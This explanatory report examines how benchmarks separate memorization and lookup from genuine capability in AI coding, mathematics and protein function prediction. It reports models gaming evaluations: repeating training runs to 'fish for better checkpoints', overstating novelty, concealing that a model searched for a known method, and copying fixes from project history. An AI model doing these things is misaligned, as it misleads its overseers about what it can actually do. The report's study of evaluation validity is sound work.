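Later tests replaced puzzles with repairs of real software. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before anyone fixed it. It edits the code, and then hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works. A human programmer fixed each of these faults years ago, and the fix, which researchers call the gold patch, is public.

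In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI found that some tests were faulty and that models remembered some of the fixes.

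OpenAI first noticed recall when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, in Django, required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identification number, the description, the gold patch and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce memorized information about the task, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded how much task-specific information came out, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced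 parts of a human fix or of a task description for at least some tasks.

The published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini received only an identification number and asked for no hints. It reproduced the fix to Django's rule for valid usernames, in both places where the rule occurs, with the right line numbers. It is hard to explain this without exposure to the fix.
- Claude named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy program, and quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. But these are lines that the fix deleted. They were in the older version of Astropy, which every model receives at the start of the task, so quoting them shows that Claude knew the program's code and is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.
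- GPT-5.2 received part of a description and produced the exact condition that the human programmer had added to Django's login code. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition too early, before the lines that look for a username under a different name. Its version would reject some valid logins.

### How much of the score is recall?

If a model reproduces a fix with details that nobody could guess, it must have seen the fix before. That doesn't show that it needed to have seen the fix to pass. The username fix replaces one symbol with two in a rule, and a competent programmer who reads the complaint could find it in minutes, so a model that remembers the fix may also be able to work it out.

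The conditions also differed. During the test itself, no other model spends 15 turns prompting the model to recall a fix. OpenAI also deliberately left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it acknowledges that the models it questioned were probably less capable. On the other hand, a model that fails to recite a fix may still benefit from having seen it, for example if that helps it find the right file.

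OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks had strong evidence or estimate how many points recall added. The closest available figure comes from the 31 almost impossible tasks, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. But the model may have guessed some of them, and memory may have helped with other tasks. A proper estimate would require equally hard tasks that the model can't have seen.

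Faulty tests make recall more valuable. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, compared with the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the examined tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. For example, one test for pylint, a program that checks Python code, required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

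A skilled programmer who has never seen the fix will usually fail such a test, while a model that remembers the name will pass, so these tasks reward recall over skill. They matter more as scores rise because they make up a growing share of the unsolved tasks.

Epoch AI still publishes results on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, so a model can't look up the fix during the test, though it may still remember it from training.

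### The successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, created by the AI company Scale AI, as a replacement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had also questioned models about these tasks and found fewer and milder signs of recall, and no model could recite a complete fix.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI examined the benchmark again. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation it had made only months earlier. AI agents working with a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had found 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

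The top score of 80.3% means that the best model solved 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the stricter count. Tests weak enough to pass an incomplete solution can't explain all of these passes, because the agents found this problem in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. In the other tasks, the model must have satisfied tests that were too strict, or met requirements that the description omitted or got wrong. It could have done this by lucky guesses, inference from the surrounding code, recall or lookup.

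According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had looked up the fix in the project's history and copied it. The firm switched to a test called DeepSWE. OpenAI has not named its own replacement but has called for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers.

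Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no ranking deserves trust unless its publisher releases the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, lists the hidden requirements in the tests, and gives a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be the most useful of these for separating recall from skill. If a model scores far higher on the full set than on the cleaner subset, the gap may reflect recall rather than skill, although the excluded tasks may also differ in difficulty from the rest.

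### Inventing a training method

A more direct way to rule out recall is to ask a model for something that people discovered only after its training ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The tested model has to invent a way to improve a language model after that model's main training. Epoch AI compares the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers had recently published that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes.

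GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and could not look the method up, because they had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU hours and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Each model was scored on how much its method improved on a strong existing method, as a percentage of SDPO's improvement on that same method. A model that only reproduces the existing method therefore gets 0%.

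Sol achieved 15% when results are compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous reading gives it 35%, but that doesn't account for how much its method slowed training. Even the modest 15% gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own reports looked better than this. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good result by luck. Fable 5 said it repeated runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. Epoch AI had to check the experiments by hand and leave out the gains from repetition.

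The result concerns one method and a few runs, and AI has done better on other research tasks. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight unpublished AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert, so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing time for experiments. The uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal is also less demanding than InnovationEval, because a separate AI agent writes the code and the score does not depend on matching a published discovery. But its problems are secret, so a model is very unlikely to have remembered their solutions.

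Two newer models that had learned about SDPO in training came out before Epoch AI finished its report. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. It did not mention SDPO in its own report, but it had searched the code it was given for that name, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

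Neither matched the original paper's result. Remembering the answer is enough for a quiz question, but here a model that remembered the idea still had to turn it into working code and find settings that made it effective. Epoch AI checked this by giving the older Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and Fable 5 still fell short of the published result.

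## Mathematics: known solutions and new proofs

Mathematics has thousands of unsolved problems, which seem well suited to testing whether an AI model does more than lookup because there is no answer to find. Experts or computers can also check a proposed proof step by step. Anyone who uses one of these problems as a test has to know that it really is unsolved, which in 2025 and 2026 was often harder to establish than whether the proof was correct.

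### Ten "open" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved conjectures. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, launched ErdosProblems.com, which collects them and labels each one as open or solved. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems that the site listed as open. All ten already had published solutions, and GPT-5 had found them by searching the literature.

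The mistake was easy to make because Bloom's site used "open" to describe the result of a search, while the word suggests that nobody has solved the problem. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. That amounts to an internet-only control with as few as one participant and no fixed search time.

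GPT-5 wrote none of the ten solutions, so if the claim was that it could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians, the claim was badly overstated. But it did find ten existing solutions that at least one professional with a search engine had failed to find. Such searches can be very hard. For example, the answer to Erdős problem 1089 is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. A search for his name and the problem's usual wording could easily miss it, and the searcher has to recognize that a statement made for another purpose settles the question. Finding such an answer could save a mathematician months of work on a solved problem, and skill at finding obscure answers can also matter for risk.

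### Seven hundred more

Feng, Trinh and their colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or universities, then repeated this on a larger scale and counted the failures. From December 2 to 9, 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site still listed as open.

Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical English, classified 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant field, quickly narrowed these to 27 promising candidates. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and asked outside experts for help when a proof was correct but might not be new.

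Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

The other 50 proofs were valid but solved a different problem from the one intended. Aletheia had not received the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often chose a different standard meaning of a technical term, which often made the problem trivial. In other cases the site or Erdős had left something out. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly hard problem that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős had misstated his question there.

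Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 meaningful answers into four categories:

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution | 2 |
| Partial AI solution | Found the first known solution to one part of a problem with several parts | 3 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution, but people later found another in the literature | 3 |
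| Literature identification | Found that the literature already contained a solution | 5 |

So five of the 13 answers seemed at least partly new. Depending on what counts as a solution, Aletheia solved 63, 13, five or two of the 700 problems.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Literature identification is plain lookup, but rediscovery is harder to interpret. The researchers read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for those three problems and saw no sign that it had taken its solutions directly from the published ones. But the logs can't rule out recall, because the underlying model's training data may have included the published solutions or later text based on them. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source.

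In Problem 397, for example, Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and a combination of two other AI systems, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, later found the same one. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from the 2012 contest that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad questions and their solutions circulate widely online, so the matching answers don't confirm that AI systems can solve the problem unaided, because the systems may all have learned from the same source.

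The team once counted nine apparently new solutions. That number fell as they searched the literature, and their count of meaningful answers fell further when they showed the solutions privately to outside experts. The proofs had held up, but working out what earlier papers had already established was the longest and most arduous part of the project, harder than checking the proofs.

Five is an upper limit, since Feng and colleagues find it "highly plausible" that people also discovered these solutions years ago but never published them because they did not seem important enough. The team thinks none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and some are about as hard as exercises for graduate students. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from existing results. Problem 1051 is the best case for novelty. Aletheia's proof uses a classical idea, but the team knew of no human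 argument that obviously inspired it, and mathematicians working with AI later extended it into a research paper.

Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". If so, the value of an open problem as a test depends on how many people have seriously tried to solve it. When hardly anyone has tried, the solution may be easy, or may already exist unnoticed in a paper about something else.

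### What a proof checker can't check

Some researchers avoid human grading by having the model write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The writer states both the theorem and its proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and what is already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. This catches mistakes that a tired human reader would miss.

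Lean's kernel receives only a statement and a proof, so it can check whether the proof is correct but not whether it is new. If a model copied Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into Lean, the kernel would accept it, even though the proof is more than two thousand years old. It would also accept a correct proof that nobody had thought of before. Establishing that a proof is new requires comparing it with what other people have written.

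A check in Lean also doesn't show that the formal statement matches the intended question, so some of Aletheia's 50 valid but pointless answers could have passed. A model that has to work in Lean can use far fewer known theorems, because people have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into it.

Ten results that OpenAI released at the start of August 2026 show the difference between a correct proof and a new one. The results came from its model Astra with Lean certificates, and *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary by the technology company noze, notes that OpenAI listed the exact formal statement of every main result. OpenAI first said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. But Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting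 proofs used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI has since corrected its claim.

One of the two is about how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. Astra improved the best known estimate, but its proof relies on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. Miller accuses OpenAI of plagiarism. The second is about groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a certain way, and Astra proved that at least one group is an exception. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

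Neither theorem was in any paper, so a nearest-neighbor program could not have produced either result, but much of the work had already been published. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers behind the second proof, called that proof "creative and at the same time elementary", which seems fair. Human mathematicians also build proofs from other people's ideas. They are supposed to credit those ideas, and readers rely on this to tell how much of a proof is new.

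### Tests that keep the answer out of reach

One way to prevent recall is to write new questions. GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, had been public for years when researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems of the same style and difficulty, in 2024. Several families of models scored lower on GSM1k, which suggests that they had partly memorized GSM8K. The strongest models of the time did about as well on both, which is good evidence that they weren't reciting stored answers. It is weaker evidence that they were reasoning, because a new problem can have the same equation as an old one. The SIM program that Huang and colleagues tested on Dolphin18K could solve problems it had never seen by borrowing an equation and changing the numbers.

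FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, makes it harder for models to reuse known solutions. Mathematicians wrote new, much more advanced problems for it, and most remain unpublished. The best models solved almost none of them when it was released in 2024, but later models have done far better. Keeping a problem unpublished protects against a model copying its answer, though the method for solving it may be in a textbook.

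First Proof, from 2026, uses lemmas that came up naturally in research. Lemmas are the smaller technical results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. The Sociable, a technology news site, describes First Proof as the work of 11 research mathematicians from universities including Harvard, Yale, Columbia and EPFL. The mathematicians had already proved the lemmas but withheld the proofs until AI developers had had a chance to try. AI systems therefore could not look up the original proofs, and every question was certain to have an answer, which nobody can promise for an open problem.

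OpenAI's attempt shows that the score can still be hard to interpret. Experts thought several of the model's proofs were probably correct. But OpenAI acknowledges that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. Staff also asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. A person who recognizes a promising strategy is contributing mathematical knowledge. So although the proofs can't have been copied from the withheld answers, they don't cleanly measure what the model can do alone. OpenAI itself describes the process as less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

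Epoch AI has since added a collection of problems that nobody is known to have solved. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, most new mathematics consists of written proofs that are hard to verify, but a computer can check some kinds of result. Epoch AI grades the problems by how much mathematicians would care about a solution. At the highest level, "breakthrough", the typical mathematician would want to hear about a solution even outside their own field. The grades also help in judging novelty, since a published solution to a breakthrough-level problem is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

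For some problems, the best published solution can serve as a retrieval baseline. If the record for packing shapes into a box is 40, a model that packs 40 may have found the solution in a paper, but a model that packs 41 can't have copied it from there. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the remaining eight. The 36 ties could have come from lookup, recall or independent discovery. The 23 improvements are much better evidence of problem solving, although Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have achieved any one of them with a few months of work.

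### A conjecture from 1946

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved a well-known problem that Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid with a spacing of 1 is a reasonable first try. Each inner point has four neighbors at distance 1, which gives about two pairs per point because each pair is shared by two points. A finer grid can give more. With a spacing of 1/5, a point also has diagonal neighbors at distance 1, because a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly five steps away in a straight line. Each inner point then has 12 neighbors at distance 1, or about six pairs per point. With a spacing of 1/65, it has 36.

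Erdős used this idea to show that the number of pairs per point can grow without limit, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. As noze explains, the OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero.

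This is far stronger evidence against lookup than the solutions to obscure Erdős problems. The question was famous, mathematicians had worked on it for 80 years, and the answer contradicted Erdős's prediction, so specialists would have known of any published counterexample. That rules out a copied solution, but the new construction could still combine known techniques.

In September 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and the second to be solved. People had already done some of the preparatory work. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder in 2013 to look for a similar breakdown in the related Euler equations, although their scenario depended on the cylinder's wall.

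Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumors about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. A proof checker can't settle such a dispute. Searching the published literature may not settle it either, because mathematicians also share ideas in drafts and conversations.

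### Hundreds of results in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, all produced by an internal model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result for roughly 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

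Checking the novelty of 13 answers had been the hardest part of the DeepMind team's work, and OpenAI had hundreds to check. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes Lean proofs, computing costs and a procedure for revising papers and their citations, but it doesn't mention any systematic search for earlier solutions. OpenAI promises better citations in future releases. Mathematicians who read the papers after their release did much of the checking for novelty.

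Normally a paper's author does much of the work of comparing an argument with earlier papers. AGMAI, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, writes in its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), that authors are usually expected to understand their argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it. Someone who understands an argument that well usually knows which earlier papers resemble it. A person who prompts a model in an unfamiliar field may not, and AGMAI warns that AI can now produce arguments that the person prompting it can neither understand nor verify.

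Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, outsiders had little besides the papers themselves, so they couldn't look for signs of lookup the way the DeepMind team had checked Aletheia's logs. About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but by October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By the same date, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of selected papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

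The lack of a formal novelty check matters less for the most famous problems. The release included results on 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where its value is 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part (the first coordinate) is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the line in the middle, where the real part is exactly 1/2.

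Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros of the Riemann zeta function only from ever-narrowing slivers along the edges of the critical strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the strip's middle line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is ruled out. The mathematician Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving something this strong without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. The proof is therefore very unlikely to have been in a journal already.

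The methods were less surprising than the theorem. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain divisors. It describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. One early reader rated its originality as "nothing much", a verdict that Leech and colleagues quote with a question mark.

Another result in the release did avoid the route that mathematicians had expected to take. Since 1970 they have known that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Nobody knew whether the same was true for fractions. The obvious plan was to define the whole numbers within the fractions in a suitable way, so that the 1970 theorem would carry over, but nobody could find such a definition. The model's 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists for fractions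 doesn't use one. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. October's theorem, that no zero lies above 7/8, implies that the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). If the hypothesis is true, the difference is at most roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, this lowers the possible error from about a hundred trillion to about a hundred million.

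The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Within a day, volunteers had verified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they answered four questions:

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already part of Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it carefully.
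- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they were identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

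None of the four questions is about novelty, but novelty was not in doubt here. Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, it carried a million-dollar prize, and generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it. A published proof could not have gone unnoticed the way a remark from 1981 did. A search for an existing solution would have found nothing, so a program that only copies solutions would have scored zero.

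Much of the material in the proof is nevertheless old. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's assessment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge's library builds directly on Mathlib alone, so it must include a proof of every theorem it uses that Mathlib lacks. A large part of its 17 million lines is therefore probably known mathematics that nobody had translated into Lean before.

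An earlier result from Anthropic followed the same pattern. An unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the middle line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says Claude drew on decades of research by mathematicians. As with AlphaEvolve's 23 improvements, the new bound can't have come from a paper that contained only the old one, though many of the tools could have.

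No ordinary paper explains the November proof, so how much of it is new remains uncertain. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can be sure the theorem is true long before they know which steps required a new idea and which a well-read specialist would have recognized.

The proof was also a joint effort. By Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had Claude begin with an easier version of the problem, then steered it towards a setting in which he thought two ideas could be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This took months of repeated work by an expert, so the proof is evidence of what a specialist and a model can achieve together. Torres notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. They are less famous but better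 evidence of what a model can do with little human help.

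## Biology: sequence similarity search against trained predictors

Since 1990, biologists have had a program called BLAST (Basic Local Alignment Search Tool) that searches for the known proteins most similar to a new one. It serves as a ready-made retrieval baseline for any model that predicts what a protein does. Mathematicians have no program that reliably finds the published result closest to a new one, which is partly why checking novelty took them so long.

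A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common kinds. Species with a common ancestor inherit its proteins. Mutations gradually change the letters, but natural selection tends to remove changes that ruin a useful protein, so related proteins often keep the same function. If experiments have shown what a yeast protein does, a human protein with a similar sequence probably does something similar. There is therefore a good scientific reason to copy the nearest neighbor's answer in biology, unlike in school algebra, where two problems with nearly the same wording can need different equations.

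### Copying a label with BLAST

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, have labels that are convenient to copy. Each type of reaction has a four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) number. The example in *ProteInfer, deep neural networks for protein functional inference* is β-amylase, EC 3.2.1.2, where the 3 stands for a broad class of reactions and each later number narrows it down. A researcher who wants to label an unfamiliar protein with BLAST goes through four steps:

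1. The researcher enters the protein's sequence, called the query.
2. BLAST finds stored sequences that share short stretches with the query and lines each of them up with it. Identical or chemically similar letters add to a match's score, and mismatches and gaps reduce it.
3. BLAST ranks the matches and gives each an E-value, the number of matches at least as good that chance alone would produce in a database of that size.
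4. If the best match has a low enough E-value, the researcher copies its label to the query.

The E-value depends on the length of the query (m), the total length of all the stored sequences (n) and the match's score on a standard scale (S, in bits):

E = m × n × 2⁻ˢ

When a query of 300 amino acids is searched against a database of 100 million amino acids, a match that scores 35 bits has an E-value of about 0.9, so roughly one unrelated protein should score as well by chance. A match that scores 55 bits has an E-value below one in a million. Doubling the database doubles both E-values, even though the matched proteins are the same.

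*DeepGO* (2017) compares its neural network with a sequence similarity baseline that finds the training protein with the highest alignment score and copies all of its labels. *Application of a hierarchical enzyme classification method* also accepts only the top match, but adds an E-value limit of 0.00001.

A low E-value is good evidence that two proteins are related, but related proteins can have different functions. *PDB-UF* tested this on 3,135 groups of proteins with known structures. About 18% belonged to superfamilies that contained enzymes from different broad EC classes. For another 25%, every significant match with a known enzyme had exactly the same EC number. The study found no similarity cutoff that would make it safe in general to copy a function from one protein to another.

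### What the CAFA challenges compare

Protein function predictors compete in a series of contests called the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA). The organizers publish protein sequences, teams submit predictions by a deadline, and laboratories later discover what some of the proteins do. In the first contest, according to *MS-kNN*, 595 proteins gained experimental labels after the deadline, and only those counted. This is an unusually good defense against contamination, because a model can't have memorized results that nobody had reported. It can still copy the functions of a protein's known relatives, and the BLAST baseline measures how well that works.

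The labels come from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary with three parts: molecular function (what a protein does chemically), biological process (what larger task it contributes to) and cellular component (where in the cell it works). A protein usually has many labels. In the second contest, CAFA2, proteins had an average of 10 labels for molecular function, 39 for biological process and 14 for cellular component.

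Each team gives every possible label a confidence between 0 and 1. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* (2016), the report on CAFA2, defines two baselines that do the same:

- **Naïve** uses only how common a label is. If 30% of the proteins in the database have it, every query gets that label with a confidence of 0.3. This method never looks at the query's sequence.
- **BLAST** finds the matches that have the label and takes the highest sequence identity among them, meaning the share of aligned positions with the same amino acid. If the closest such match is 62% identical to the query, the confidence is 0.62.

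Both baselines used experimentally labeled proteins from the Swiss-Prot database as it stood when the contest began. A later copy would have unfairly given them more related proteins to copy labels from than the competitors had.

CAFA's main score is Fmax. One picks a threshold t and counts a label as predicted if its confidence is at least t. Precision is the share of a protein's predicted labels that are right, averaged over the proteins with at least one prediction. Recall is the share of its true labels that the method predicted, averaged over all proteins. Fmax combines the two and takes the best result over all thresholds:

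Fmax = max over t of [2 × precision(t) × recall(t) ÷ (precision(t) + recall(t))]

Suppose a method has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 at a low threshold, for an F1 score of 0.62. At a higher threshold it makes fewer predictions, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, for an F1 score of 0.53. If those were the only two thresholds, its Fmax would be 0.62.

In one part of CAFA2, the top methods scored about 0.6 and "considerably surpassed the two baseline models", according to the report. They evidently got more from the data than the closest match alone provides.

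In the third contest, CAFA3, the best entry for cellular component beat the Naïve method, which uses label counts to give every protein the same answer, by only about 0.07 in Fmax. *An Effective GCN-based Hierarchical Multi-label classification for Protein Function Prediction* (2021) lists the Naïve method's Fmax on CAFA3 data as 0.331 for molecular function, 0.253 for biological process and 0.541 for cellular component. *Domain-PFP allows protein function prediction using function-aware domain embedding representations* reports 0.63 for its own method on cellular component, 0.02 higher than the best CAFA3 entry, which implies that entry scored about 0.61. The CAFA2 report explains that the Naïve method does well because labels such as "organelle" and "cytoplasm" apply to so many proteins.

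*The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction* compared the top methods from the first three contests on a shared set of proteins and found less improvement from CAFA2 to CAFA3 than from CAFA1 to CAFA2.

Developers can also use BLAST as an ingredient. Domain-PFP is a trained predictor that looks at domains, the reusable building blocks of proteins, and adding BLAST to it consistently raised its Fmax on CAFA3. The search must therefore have supplied something that the trained part lacked. *A thorough analysis of the contribution of experimental, derived and sequence-based predicted* protein interactions gives a simple formula for merging two predictors with confidences P₁ and P₂:

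P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂)

Confidences of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8, and a label gets a high score if either method is sure of it. The formula works badly if both methods tend to make the same mistakes, because it then counts the same evidence twice.

### Enzymes with and without close relatives

An average score can hide that a model does well only on proteins with close known relatives. Studies of enzymes therefore often sort the test proteins by their similarity to the training data.

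*Application of a hierarchical enzyme classification method* (2015), an early comparison, tested how well programs could tell enzymes from other proteins on data filtered to a maximum of 70% sequence identity. BLAST got 89% right, about the same as EFICAz, a popular specialized tool (88.9%), while the study's own trained system, ECemble, got 94.9%. All three did worse when the limit fell to 40%, and BLAST, which then had fewer close relatives to copy from, lost the most accuracy.

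Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. They turn each protein into an embedding, which can place two proteins close together even if few of their amino acids match. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* describes HiFi-NN, a program that searches these embeddings for a protein's nearest neighbors. Its developers compared it with DIAMOND BLASTp, a fast version of protein BLAST, by having both search the same collection. They repeated the test at nine levels of sequence identity, from 10% to 90%. HiFi-NN did better at almost every level, with the largest advantage between 10% and 50%.

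HiFi-NN is itself a nearest-neighbor program, so it beat BLAST by retrieving better matches. Each test set had only about 200 proteins, so a lead of one percentage point is about two proteins.

How much close relatives help depends on how precise the answer has to be. *EC-Bench* tested a range of predictors twice, once with possible close relatives in the training data and once with a 30% limit on similarity. The best scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, were:

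| Task | Close relatives allowed | At most 30% similar |
|---|---|---|
| Broad class (first part of the EC number) | 0.906 | 0.895 |
| Full EC number | 0.639 | 0.524 |

Without close relatives, the best score for the broad class barely changed, while the best score for the full number fell by almost a fifth. A distant relative is often enough to identify the kind of reaction, but the exact reaction can change with a few amino acids.

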